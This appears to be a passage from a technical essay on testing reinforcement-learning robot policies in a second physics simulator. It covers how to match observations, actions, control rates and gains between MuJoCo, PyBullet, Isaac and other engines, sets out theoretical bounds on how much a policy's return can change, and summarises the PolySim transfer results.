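Ant is a standard task in which a four-legged robot with eight motors learns to run forwards. In the current MuJoCo version, Ant-v5, the observation has 105 entries, according to Gymnasium's *Ant*. A CodeProject tutorial shows that the observation in the PyBullet version, AntBulletEnv-v0, has 28. The right-hand column shows how the PyBullet version's source code builds them.

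| Quantity | MuJoCo Ant-v5 | PyBullet AntBulletEnv-v0 |
|---|---|---|
| Torso height | 1 | 1, relative to the starting height |
| Torso orientation | 4, a quaternion | 2, roll and pitch |
| Direction to the target | 0 | 2, a sine and a cosine |
| Torso velocity | 3 | 3, relative to the heading and multiplied by 0.3 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3 | 0 |
| Joint angles | 8, in radians | 8, scaled by the joint's limits |
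| Joint speeds | 8 | 8, scaled |
| Contact | 78, forces and torques on 13 body parts | 4, one on/off value per foot |
| **Total** | **105** | **28** |

To run a MuJoCo policy in PyBullet, a translator can undo most of the scaling in PyBullet's observation vector. It can also rebuild the quaternion, because the vector includes roll and pitch, and the translator can get the heading almost exactly from the direction to the target, which is a kilometre straight ahead. The vector omits angular velocity, but the translator can read it from the engine's state.

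The contact forces are the main obstacle, because four on/off values cannot determine 78 forces and torques. Bullet does compute contact forces, but someone would have to add them up in MuJoCo's format, and they would still come from a different contact model. It is easier to train the agent without contact forces. Gymnasium has an option to omit them, leaving 27 entries that the translator can supply.

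The number of entries also depends on the environment's version and implementation. Ant-v3 had 111 entries, of which 84 were contact forces and torques. Six of those 84 described the ground and were always zero, so Ant-v5 drops them, leaving 105. With some versions of the MuJoCo interface, all 84 were zero. Gymnasium's Ant-v4 leaves out the contact entries by default, and the Ant-v5 in EnvPool, a faster reimplementation, has 27 entries.

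If an observation entry is always zero in training, the translator should keep it at zero in the second simulator. Training changes a weight in the network's first layer in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights for that entry typically keep their random starting values. If the second simulator supplies real forces in that entry, those weights add noise to the policy's calculations.

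The evaluator also needs to match the order of the legs. Gymnasium's observations start with the front left leg and its actions with the back right one, so each needs its own reordering. Unofficial documentation can be misleading. The PyBullet user notes list 29 entries, including a full quaternion. The robot's 15 position and 14 velocity variables also total 29, so the notes probably describe the engine's state rather than what the agent observes.

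In *RealAnt*, Boney, Sainio and colleagues (2020) avoided these problems by design. They built a cheap physical version of the robot and simulated it in both MuJoCo and PyBullet, with the same dimensions, states and actions, and the same kind of delayed, noisy observations.

### Descriptor files and common interfaces

A descriptor file records what a policy's inputs and outputs mean, so nobody has to work them out from the training code. Isaac Lab's *IO Descriptors 101* explains how to export one. For each observation, the file can list the name, position, units, axes, joint order, offsets, scale and history length. Zhao and colleagues' software uses the file to rebuild the observations, including their history, in MuJoCo and to run the policy on real robots.

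Isaac Lab measures the length of each observation automatically, but programmers type in the units and axes by hand, so the file can contain mistakes. Another Isaac Lab tool, LEAPP, packages the policy with its processing steps, then replays recorded data to check that the package gives the same outputs. This catches export errors, but not wrong inputs from a second simulator.

Another approach is to put several simulators behind a common interface. *RoboVerse* (2025) introduces one called MetaSim, which lets an evaluator run a walking policy in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim or MuJoCo by changing one word in a command. LeCAR-Lab's *HumanoidVerse* similarly keeps simulators separate from tasks and training algorithms. ProtoMotions converts each simulator's data to a single format for the robot's state, described in *Simulator State*, which puts the quaternion's scalar last.

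Sharing code between the two simulators saves a lot of work but makes the test narrower. If they share the level generator, the observation function and the scorer, only the physics engine differs, and a mistake in the shared code affects results in both simulators equally.

### Checking both simulators in the same state

Whichever method the evaluator uses, the most direct check is to put both simulators in the same state and compare the observation vectors that the policy receives.

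1. Choose an awkward state. An upright, motionless robot hides most errors, because many entries are zero or equal. Tilt and turn the torso by different amounts about each axis, and give every joint its own angle and speed.
2. Switch off the noise and load the state into both simulators. Recalculate the observations without advancing time, since the dynamics would otherwise add differences of their own. Some values can be out of date at this point: Gymnasium's developers fixed a bug in which reported positions were one physics step behind.
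3. Run the second simulator's observations through the translator and compare the two vectors entry by entry, both before and after normalisation.
4. Change one variable at a time and check that the same entries move in both vectors, by the same amount.
5. Repeat this for many random states, then give both vectors to the policy and compare its actions.

The pattern of errors often identifies the cause. A ratio of 57.3 suggests a mix-up between degrees and radians, two swapped values suggest a different joint order, and a difference of 9.81 suggests that gravity is handled differently. If all four numbers in a quaternion have the wrong sign, the orientation is still correct, because $q$ and $-q$ describe the same rotation. But the policy may respond to them differently, so the translator should follow the sign convention used in training.

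Stacked observations and contact forces need a different check. For stacked observations, the evaluator can play the same recorded sequence of states through both simulators' observation code. Contact forces depend on the engine's contact model, so they may differ even when the code is right, but their total is predictable when the robot is at rest. Gymnasium's ant has a mass of 911 grams, so before any clipping, the upward forces from the ground should add up to about 8.9 newtons in either simulator.

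## Matching what the agent can do, and when

Even if a policy receives identical observations in two simulators, its actions can move the robot differently. The policy outputs a list of numbers, and the simulator's action interface determines which quantity each number sets, how it is scaled, how long it applies and what range it is clipped to.

### Five levels of action

A physics engine moves a simulated robot by applying a torque, or turning force, at each joint. A policy can output the torques directly, or it can output something more abstract, such as a target angle, which a low-level controller, usually a short fixed formula, converts into torques.

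| Level | What the policy outputs | What an output of 0.5 might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | A turning force for each joint | Push with 0.5 newton-metres |
| Joint velocity | A target speed for each joint | Turn at 0.5 radians per second |
| Joint position | A target angle for each joint | Go to 0.5 radians and stay there |
| Path | A series of future positions | Be 0.5 metres further on at the next point |
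| Discrete command | A choice from a list | Open the gripper, if anything above 0 means "open" |

Suppose a freely turning wheel with a moment of inertia of 0.1 kg m² receives a constant command of 0.5 for two seconds. If the command is a torque, the wheel turns 10 radians and is still speeding up. If it is a velocity, the wheel turns about 1 radian, and if it is a position, the wheel stops at 0.5 radians.

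Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues (2026, *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*) write of a policy's outputs that "the actuator gives them meaning". They trained policies in MuJoCo to pick up a block, then ran them on a real Franka arm. In simulation, the gripper closed when the policy's gripper output was below 0 and opened otherwise. On the real arm, they usually set the gripper to close below −0.2, open at 0.9 or above and stay as it was in between, because it grasped better that way. With those settings, an output of 0.5 left the real gripper unchanged, although it opened the simulated one.

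Azimi and colleagues also compared four kinds of arm command. In simulation, all four succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts. On the real arm, over 12 trials each, policies that set joint velocities or changes in joint position succeeded every time. Policies that set changes in the gripper's pose (its position and orientation) succeeded in 42% of trials, and those that set the pose's velocity never succeeded. Pose commands need an extra calculation to find suitable joint angles, and Azimi and colleagues suggest that this calculation carries small errors in the arm's modelled dimensions into the joint targets. The calculation can also produce commands for abrupt movements that real motors cannot follow.

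The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also changed the action scales between simulation and the robot, by different factors for different commands. For joint velocity in the picking task, they reduced the scale from 1.0 to 0.20, so the same output produced a command for a fifth of the speed. But an earlier comparison of 13 action spaces, *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning* (2023), also found that joint velocity transferred best to a real arm.

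When a policy outputs changes in position, the evaluator also has to know what each change is added to. Suppose each action adds 0.1 radians and the joint is stuck. If the controller adds to the joint's current angle, the target stays 0.1 radians ahead of the joint. If it adds to the previous target, the target is 0.5 radians ahead after five actions, and the controller pushes five times as hard.

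### The position controller

Many robot policies output joint positions. The usual controller for them calculates

$$\tau = k_p(q^* - q) - k_d\,\dot q, \qquad q^* = q_0 + s\,a,$$

where $\tau$ is the torque, $q$ the joint's angle, $\dot q$ its angular velocity and $q^*$ the target. The target is a default angle $q_0$ plus the action $a$ multiplied by a scale $s$. The gain $k_p$ works like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and $k_d$ damps the movement. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the settings reference for a package that trains walking robots, uses this formula for the target with a default scale of 0.5. Changing one letter in the settings makes the same package treat actions as velocities or torques.

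For example, suppose a joint has an inertia of 0.1 kg m², $k_p = 40$ newton-metres per radian, $k_d = 4$ newton-metre-seconds per radian and a scale of 0.5. It starts at rest at its default angle and receives an action of 0.4, so its target is 0.2 radians away. The table shows what happens if the second simulator halves $k_p$ or the scale. In the last column, a constant load of 2 newton-metres, such as the weight of a leg, opposes the movement.

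| Setting | First torque, no load (N m) | Movement after 0.1 s, no load (rad) | Final movement, no load (rad) | Final movement, with load (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 8 | 0.119 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| $k_p$ halved | 4 | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scale halved | 4 | 0.059 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The two errors look alike at first but need different fixes. If the scale is half its training value, the translator can double the action. If the gain is wrong, the simplest fix is to copy the training gains into the second simulator.

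Where the gains are fixed, the translator can calculate the torque that the training controller would have applied and find a target that produces the same torque with the new gains. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, a study of how gains affect robot learning, give the conversion:

$$q^*_{\text{new}} = q + \frac{\tau + k_d'\,\dot q}{k_p'},$$

where $k_p'$ and $k_d'$ are the new gains. For the joint above with $k_p' = 20$, the first target is 0.4 radians instead of 0.2. The right target changes as the joint moves, so the conversion is exact only if the translator repeats it every time the controller updates the torque. Bronars and colleagues used the formula to convert recorded torques and held each target for a while before sending the next. The converted recordings still completed their tasks more than 90% of the time with as few as 20 targets per second.

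Evaluators sometimes change the gains on purpose. NVIDIA's *Sim-to-MuJoCo Transfer* recommends trying a gain multiplier of 0.3 if a robot trained in Isaac Lab is unstable in MuJoCo. In the example, this would lower $k_p$ to 12 and leave the loaded joint 0.03 radians from its default angle instead of 0.15. A robot that walks only after this change has passed a different test from one that walks with its training gains, so the evaluator should report the multiplier.

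Some policies also observe their own previous action. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the observation includes the previous raw action, before any scaling. If a translator doubles an action of 0.4 to correct the scale, the next observation should still contain 0.4.

### Fifty actions per second

A policy usually acts only once every several physics steps. The number of steps per action is the decimation, $d$. If each step lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, the policy acts at a frequency of

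$$f = \frac{1}{d\,\Delta t}.$$

Suppose the training simulator runs at 200 steps per second ($\Delta t = 0.005$) and $d = 4$, so the policy acts every 0.02 seconds, or at 50 Hz. If the evaluator keeps $d = 4$ in a simulator that runs at 500 steps per second, the policy acts every 0.008 seconds, or at 125 Hz, which is 2.5 times too fast. Setting $d = 10$ restores 50 Hz. *Agentic Robot Creation* uses both combinations, with 4 steps of 0.005 seconds per action for three of its robots and 10 steps of 0.002 seconds for the fourth. In both cases, the joint targets stay constant between actions.

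How much a wrong frequency matters depends on the policy. One that outputs absolute joint angles and has no memory might still work, since it would only correct itself more often. A policy that times its steps by counting actions would command them 2.5 times too fast.

A different control rate can also affect policies that output changes to a control signal. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), each action changes a control signal by at most 0.01. The policy acts at 100 Hz, so the signal can change by at most 1 per second. At 250 Hz, the same policy could change it by up to 2.5 per second.

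The scorer needs checking too, because an episode limit of 1,000 actions allows 20 seconds at 50 Hz but 8 seconds at 125 Hz. A robot could lose most of its score simply because it had less time to walk.

Sometimes the physics rate isn't a multiple of the action rate. A simulator with 240 steps per second would need 4.8 steps per action to reach 50 Hz. The evaluator could use 5 steps, which gives 48 Hz, or mix four groups of 5 steps with one group of 4, which averages 50 Hz. Changing the physics step to 0.005 seconds would give exactly 50 Hz, but it would change how the engine computes contact. In the hall with the thin wall, a longer step could bring back the tunnelling that the evaluator was using the second simulator to expose.

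The low-level controller runs at its own frequency. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy sends a new target pose to a robot arm 10 times per second, while the controller updates the torques 500 times per second. If a second simulator updated the torque only when the policy acts, the example joint would hold its first torque of 8 newton-metres for 0.1 seconds. It would reach 0.4 radians, twice as far as intended, at a speed of 8 radians per second. The next torque would be −40 newton-metres, and the swings would keep growing.

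A lower policy frequency can make transfer easier if the policy was trained at that frequency. Bronars and colleagues trained separate policies at frequencies from 10 to 100 Hz and ran them on a real arm. At 100 Hz, 21.8% of runs ended in rapid shaking, compared with 5.0% at 10 Hz, probably because the joints had time to settle between actions at the lower frequency. This result does not justify slowing a 100 Hz policy to 10 Hz for the test, since that policy never learned to act at 10 Hz.

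### Delays, clipping and motor limits

Most simulators pause while the policy computes its next action, but the real world does not. *RAD-LAD* (2026) lists computing times for driving systems from 12 milliseconds to 2.5 seconds, on various hardware. A car at 50 km/h travels about 17 cm in 12 milliseconds and 35 metres in 2.5 seconds.

If the training simulator included a delay, the evaluator can reproduce it by holding each action in a queue. The delay has to match in seconds, not steps. Eight steps last 40 milliseconds in a simulator with 5-millisecond steps but only 16 milliseconds in one with 2-millisecond steps, so the second simulator would need 20 steps.

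Clipping is another easy setting to miss. A policy network can output any number, and the training code often limits it to between −1 and 1. Simple clipping turns an output of 3 into 1 and leaves 0.5 alone, while some code instead applies the tanh function, which turns 3 into 0.995 and 0.5 into 0.46. If the evaluation code does neither, an output of 3 would move the joint three times as far as any action did in training. The evaluator should apply the same rule as in training, before multiplying by the action scale.

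A motor's torque limit is different because it is part of the robot. With a limit of 5 newton-metres, the example joint would start with 5 newton-metres of torque instead of 8 and accelerate more slowly. *Emergent Dexterity* left torque limits out of training because they distorted the relation between actions and motion and made learning worse, but the real robot still enforces them for safety. A second simulator with realistic limits would therefore test the policy under a constraint it will face on the real robot. Removing the limits to match training would make the test less informative.

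As a rough rule, the evaluator should match units, scales, joint order and action frequency between simulators, because these are conventions. Motor strength and delay are properties of the machine. The evaluator should match these between simulators too when isolating the effect of the physics engine, but should match them to the real robot when predicting its performance.

### A failure from two settings

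Changes to the action interface can make a policy fail even when the physics engine stays the same. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) used such changes to imitate the move from simulation to reality. Their agent controls Tycho, a seven-jointed arm that holds chopsticks, and has to touch a small hanging ball. It observes the positions of the ball and the chopsticks, and each action changes the desired pose of the chopsticks.

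The researchers trained a policy in one version of the simulator and moved it to a second version with twice the control frequency and different action bounds. They repeated the training four times and tested each resulting policy twice. The second version gave reward only for touching the ball, and the transferred policies earned none, so a new agent that tried to learn the task from their attempts also failed.

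The team was studying how to learn after a failed transfer, and found that a varied set of exploratory policies worked much better. Those policies did not do the task reliably either, but with some random actions they occasionally touched the ball, and the new agent could learn from that.

The experiment suggests that testers may learn little about physics from an agent's score of zero in a second simulator. Both settings changed together, so the experiment does not show which one caused the failure. The all-or-nothing reward also gives a policy that stops just short of the ball the same score as one that never moves. A translator that held each action for two control steps and rescaled it to the new bounds might have made the policy work.

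### Putting a shared controller in between

An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by having the policy choose a path and a standard controller follow it. nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from recorded journeys, works this way. According to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, driving systems submit a series of future positions and headings. A controller then turns these into motion that a car could perform, partly to stop entrants from cheating with impossible paths.

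nuPlan's standard controller is a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which chooses commands by balancing the error in following the path against the effort of correcting it. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts a similar controller for its policies that output paths. One part turns the error in speed into an acceleration. Another uses the car's sideways error, heading error and current steering angle to decide how quickly to turn the wheels.

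*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast driving simulator in which cars learn by driving among copies of themselves. The researchers tested a policy trained there in a different simulator, nuPlan. The policy's actions set the car's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes. The researchers ran these actions through nuPlan's standard LQR controller, so changes to the controller did not contribute to the result. The policy scored 94.19 out of 100 on nuPlan's main set of scenarios, slightly ahead of the 93.8 reported for Gigaflow, an earlier system trained in a similar way.

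Changing only the controller can move a result by almost three points, which is larger than that gap. *CaRL* (2025), which trains another driving policy, reports that following the human driver's original path in nuPlan scored 93.53 with the standard LQR controller and 96.24 with a more accurate version. Moving the car exactly along the path added only another 0.15. These figures come from a version of the benchmark in which other traffic does not react to the car, so they do not apply directly to TerraZero's score.

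Using the same controller for every planner therefore makes the planners easier to compare, but it also hides part of the mismatch. Suppose the car steers 10% less in the second simulator than it did in training. A policy that controls the steering directly has to compensate for the difference itself. A tracking controller between the policy and the car would measure the sideways error and correct it, so a policy that could not have compensated may still do well. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that its policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another driving simulator, until training included random variation in steering and acceleration.

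TerraZero's policy also had help from its training, which varied how strongly each car responded to its controls and included those values in the observation, so the researchers could set them for the benchmark without retraining. It had trained on nuPlan's maps as well. Its score is good evidence that it can plan a route through traffic in another simulator, but weaker evidence that it could handle an unfamiliar car.

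Whether this is a problem depends on the deployed system. If the real car will use the same tracking controller, the controller is part of the agent and belongs in the test. Otherwise, it would help to run the policy both with the shared controller and with the second simulator's own controls. A large difference between the two scores would suggest that the problem is in control rather than planning.

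### The step-response check

The most direct way to compare two action interfaces is to send the same sequence of actions to both simulators, without running the policy, and compare the motion. In the simplest version, called a step response test, one action jumps from zero to a fixed value and stays there.

1. Hold the robot's torso fixed in mid-air, so that balance and ground contact do not affect the result. Start both simulators in the same state and switch off gravity and random variation.
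2. Send one joint an action of 0.4 for one second, which is 50 actions at 50 Hz, and keep every other action at zero. Record the joint's angle, speed and torque against time in seconds.
3. Repeat with smaller, larger and negative actions, then with gravity on, and then for the other joints.
4. Play back a sequence of actions that the policy produced in training, including its fastest movements.

NVIDIA's MuJoCo tool can save joint positions, velocities and torques at every step, which is most of the data needed. Many faults leave a recognisable pattern.

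| Difference in the second simulator | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The wrong joint moves, or the right one moves backwards | Joint order or sign |
| The 50 actions finish in 0.4 seconds | Decimation copied without adjusting for the physics step |
| The joint stops at half the distance, with gravity off | Action scale |
| The joint reaches its target with gravity off but sags more with it on | Lower $k_p$ |
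| The movement has the right shape but starts late | Delay |
| Small movements match but large ones are slower or fall short | Clipping or a motor limit |
| The torque starts out the same but the joint speeds up more slowly | Higher inertia |

Inertia can differ because of an easily overlooked setting. A motor's spinning rotor adds to the inertia of its joint, but Isaac Gym sets this contribution to zero by default. *SKooP* (2026), which moves walking policies from Isaac Gym to MuJoCo, reports that a value of zero causes failure in MuJoCo, and its tests there use 0.005 kg m² instead. That would add 5% to the inertia of the example joint but double the inertia of a light joint that started with 0.005 kg m².

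For a more demanding version, the evaluator can send smooth back-and-forth commands at several speeds. Bronars and colleagues did this with a real arm and adjusted their simulator to minimise

$$\sum_t \left\| x_{\text{real}}(t) - x_{\text{sim}}(t) \right\|^2,$$

where $x$ contains the joint angles and velocities. The same sum can compare two simulators. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting the second simulator until the sum is close to zero may tune away the physical differences that were the reason for using it. It is better to correct the interface settings and report the difference that remains.

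A close match also does not guarantee that the policy will transfer. In experiments by Bronars and colleagues, the simulated arm matched the real one most closely with stiff, heavily damped controllers, which gave errors more than ten times smaller than other settings. Yet policies that used those controllers transferred worst and often made the arm shake. The controllers were stable when they followed smooth commands. The arm shook only when a policy was reacting to its motion, probably because stiff controllers produce large torques in response to small errors, and the policy then reacts to those torques.

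## How similar the dynamics must be

Two simulators that match in observations, actions and timing still differ in their dynamics. The condition in the LessWrong reply was "somewhat similar dynamics". The slippery floor in the hall showed that even a good agent fails if the second simulator is too different. It is harder to say how much similarity is enough.

### Where physics engines differ

Simulators can agree closely on jointed machines. *Comparison and Evaluation of Different Simulation Environments for Rigid Body Systems* (Shao, Dahmen and Roßmann, 2025) compares four engineering simulators on the same forestry crane, which has 21 parts and 27 joints, using identical masses and control signals. The forces at the crane's most critical joint were largely consistent across all four. One of the simulators has no built-in contact calculations, so the agreement applies to joints, not contact.

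Engines tend to differ in how they handle contact. When one object ends a step slightly inside another, the engine has to push them apart. By default, PhysX does this within a single step (hard contact). MuJoCo spreads the push over several steps, as if the surfaces were slightly springy (soft contact). Removing a 20-millimetre overlap takes a speed of 5 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, but only 0.5 metres per second over 40 milliseconds.

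*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* measures the effect. The researchers placed a simulated can in a thin-walled basket in 300 resting poses and ran the scene in both engines with no robot present. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and travelled at least 4 cm.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed (m/s) | Time to remove the overlap (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
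| PhysX, the benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 | 2.6 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 | 16.5 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 | 169 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 | 38.6 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 | 10.6 |

The poses were all close to one that had already gone wrong, so 91% is not a typical failure rate. But the table shows that changing one setting within an engine can matter as much as changing the engine. The version matters too, since the overlaps came from false contacts in PhysX 5.3.1, and the threshold from version 5.4.0 removed them in the cases the researchers traced.

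An engine's general type is also a poor guide to how it behaves. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey covering simulators for robot hands, puts Bullet and PhysX in the same family of contact models and MuJoCo in another. But in the can experiments, Bullet's default settings pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at 1.02 metres per second, almost the same as MuJoCo's 1.05. Turning up Bullet's error correction raised its speed to 10.22 metres per second.

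Simulators can also differ in how they model friction. In the usual model, a surface pressed with force $N$ can resist a sideways push of up to $\mu N$ in any direction, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Plotted against $N$, this limit forms a cone. Some engines simplify the cone to a pyramid, which biases friction towards the corners, according to the survey. With a load of 100 newtons and $\mu = 0.5$, the cone allows 50 newtons in every direction. A four-sided pyramid that fits inside it allows 50 newtons at the corners but only 35 halfway between them, so a robot's grip depends on which way it is heading.

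The integrator is the rule that turns accelerations into new speeds and positions. Shao and colleagues list semi-implicit and implicit methods as the common choices. Suppose a mass oscillates on a frictionless spring at 20 radians per second, and the engine takes steps of 0.005 seconds. The semi-implicit Euler method keeps the amplitude nearly constant. The fully implicit Euler method shrinks it to 37% of its starting value within a second, or to 82% with steps of 0.001 seconds. The fully implicit method thus adds damping that nobody specified, and a policy could learn to rely on it.

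Engines also represent joints differently. Some track each body separately and add forces to hold the joints together, so the parts can drift slightly apart. Others store only the joint angles, so the parts cannot separate. A joint's limit works much like a contact, and a soft limit lets a knee bend slightly too far before pushing it back.

These choices can differ even between simulations that use the same engine. *Simulation-Ready Cluttered Scene Estimation via Physics-aware Joint Shape and Pose Optimization* (2026) uses MuJoCo with an implicit integrator, a full friction cone and several contact points per pair of shapes, none of which is the default. It also reports that MuJoCo's default contact model lets objects slip gradually.

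### A bound on the change in return

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, limits how much a policy's return can change when only the dynamics change. It measures the difference between two simulators by total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If an action leads to a fall 3% of the time in one simulator and 4% in the other, and the outcomes are otherwise the same, the distance is 0.01. If the simulators have no possible next states in common, the distance is 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest distance over all states and actions.

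Suppose that the two simulators share their states, actions, discount and reward function, and that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $V_1(s)$ and $V_2(s)$ be the same policy's expected returns from state $s$ in each. The immediate reward is the same in both, so it cancels:

$$V_1(s) - V_2(s) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')] - \mathbb{E}_2[V_2(s')]\right),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ shows which simulator produces it. Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_2[V_1(s')]$ gives

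$$V_1(s) - V_2(s) = \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_1[V_1(s')] - \mathbb{E}_2[V_1(s')]\right) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_2[V_1(s') - V_2(s')].$$

Every value of $V_1$ lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a share $\epsilon$ of the probability therefore changes the first term by at most $\gamma\epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If $D$ is the largest difference between $V_1$ and $V_2$ at any state, the second term is at most $\gamma D$. This means that $D \le \gamma\epsilon R_{\max}/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives

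$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is 99. The highest possible return is 100, so a policy with that return in training could have a return of 1 in the second simulator without violating the bound.

Some of this is slack in the proof, which counts the full $\epsilon$ again at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much probability the two simulators still have in common, and obtain

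$$D \le R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}\right).$$

This bound gives 49.7 for the same numbers and can't be tightened, because they also construct a case that reaches it. In a robot version of that case, the robot stands forever in one simulator and earns 1 per step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling over and earning nothing from then on. Its return is 100 in the first simulator and about 50.3 in the second.

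For physics engines, even the improved bound is usually too loose to be informative. Most engines are nearly deterministic, so a given state and action lead to one next state. If two engines place the robot's foot a thousandth of a millimetre apart, their outcomes do not overlap and $\epsilon$ is 1. With a maximum return of 100, the simulation lemma then gives a bound of 9,900 and the improved version gives 99.

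### Measuring how far apart the outcomes are

Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. It is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other, so two feet that land a micrometre apart are a micrometre apart. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use it to prove that

$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma K)}.$$

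Here $\Delta$ is the largest Wasserstein distance between the simulators' next states, and $K_R$ is the most the reward can change per unit of distance. $K$ is a stretch factor. If two copies of the robot start 1 mm apart, they are at most $K$ mm apart one step later. If the simulators have different stretch factors, $K$ is the smaller one.

The bound depends heavily on $K$. Suppose the engines' next states differ by at most 1 mm, the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, and $\gamma$ is again 0.99. With $K = 0.9$, the bound is about 0.9 out of 100, which is a useful guarantee. With $K = 1$ it is 9.9, and with $K = 1.01$ it is 990. Once $K$ reaches about 1.0101, there is no bound.

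The theorem is for a system with a single action, so applying it to an agent means treating the policy and the simulator as one system. A policy that corrects small errors brings nearby states closer together and can lower $K$. Near a tipping point, though, a robot can stay standing from one state and fall from another a millimetre away. A reward given only for full success also breaks the assumption about $K_R$, because it can jump from 0 to 1 between almost identical states. The guarantee is therefore strongest for smooth movement and weakest for falls, impacts and all-or-nothing tasks, where evaluators most need it.

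All these bounds use the worst difference over every state, including states the agent never reaches. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that a simulator mainly has to be accurate in the states that relevant policies visit. For example, it could omit a television showing static in the background and still give every policy the right return. High average accuracy is not enough, because a simulator that is 99% accurate on average could still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to exploit.

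In the hall with the thin wall, the two time steps give different results mainly at the wall. The simulators are therefore nearly the same for an agent that uses the doorway, but very different for the agent that runs through the wall. This means an evaluator cannot use a single measure of distance between two simulators to predict whether a given agent will transfer.

### The tuning dilemma

An evaluator can make the second simulator more like the training simulator by tuning its contact softness and damping, but if objects then move exactly as they did in training, there is no shift left to test. Large remaining differences may make the test impossible for any policy to pass.

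A reasonable working criterion has three parts:

1. The task is solvable in both simulators.
2. Parameters with a known value are equal, including masses, dimensions, gravity, friction coefficients, motor limits and collision shapes.
3. Differences in modelling remain, such as the contact rule, the form of the friction limit and the integrator.

To check the first part, the evaluator can train a new agent in the second simulator. Its success would show that some policy works there, but perhaps not one that would also work in the training simulator, because the two might require opposite responses to the same observation. Training one agent in both simulators is more convincing. If it succeeds in both, a shared solution exists, and an agent that trained in only one and fails in the other has not learned it.

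The boundary between parameters and modelling is not always clear. MuJoCo's contact time constant has no direct equivalent in PhysX, yet changing it from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised the share of thrown cans from 5% to 42%. For a setting like this, the evaluator could use the engine's default, measure a real object, or run the test over a range of plausible values. Most importantly, the evaluator should make this choice before running the agent, because adjusting the setting until the agent succeeds fits the test to the agent.

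This criterion does not give a threshold, and simulators with equal parameters can still behave differently. A friction coefficient of 0.5 has a slightly different effect with a friction pyramid than with a friction cone. I think this difference is worth testing, since the value is correct in both and only the approximation differs.

### PolySim: one humanoid, four simulators

*PolySim*, which trains a humanoid's controller in several simulators at once, comes close to meeting this criterion. Its software aligns the simulators in three steps:

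1. *Physics harmonisation* starts from one specification of the robot and scene and sets each simulator's friction, contact settings, motor models, gains, gravity, time step and body properties to match it as closely as possible. Differences that come from the contact solver or integrator stay in place.
2. *API translation* gives the policy the same quantities in the same layout and reference frames, whichever simulator produced them.
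3. *Numerical normalisation* converts units, rescales actions from the range −1 to 1 to each engine's joint ranges, and applies consistent clipping.

The researchers trained policies to imitate 14 human motions on a simulated Unitree G1. They trained in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis (another physics simulator) and kept MuJoCo for testing, where the policies got no further training. An attempt failed if the average error in body position exceeded 0.5 metres at any point. The table gives the success rates for four of the combinations of training simulators.

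| Trained in | Isaac Gym | Isaac Sim | Genesis | MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 100% | 12.1% |
| Isaac Gym | 100% | 32.1% | 22.9% | 50.0% |
| Isaac Sim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 60.0% | 3.6% |
| Isaac Sim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |

Policies trained in one simulator did well there but usually did much worse in others. A policy trained in both Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim succeeded every time in both, so a shared solution existed, but training in either one alone had not produced it.

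Two results in the table are surprising. First, policies transferred poorly between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim, even though both run on PhysX, as *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes. Policies moved from Genesis to Isaac Sim succeeded in 72.1% of attempts. Either the two NVIDIA simulators use PhysX very differently or the alignment missed something. Second, success depended on the direction of transfer. Isaac Gym policies succeeded half the time in MuJoCo and 22.9% of the time in Genesis, but Genesis policies almost never succeeded in Isaac Gym. The distance between two simulators is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference by itself.

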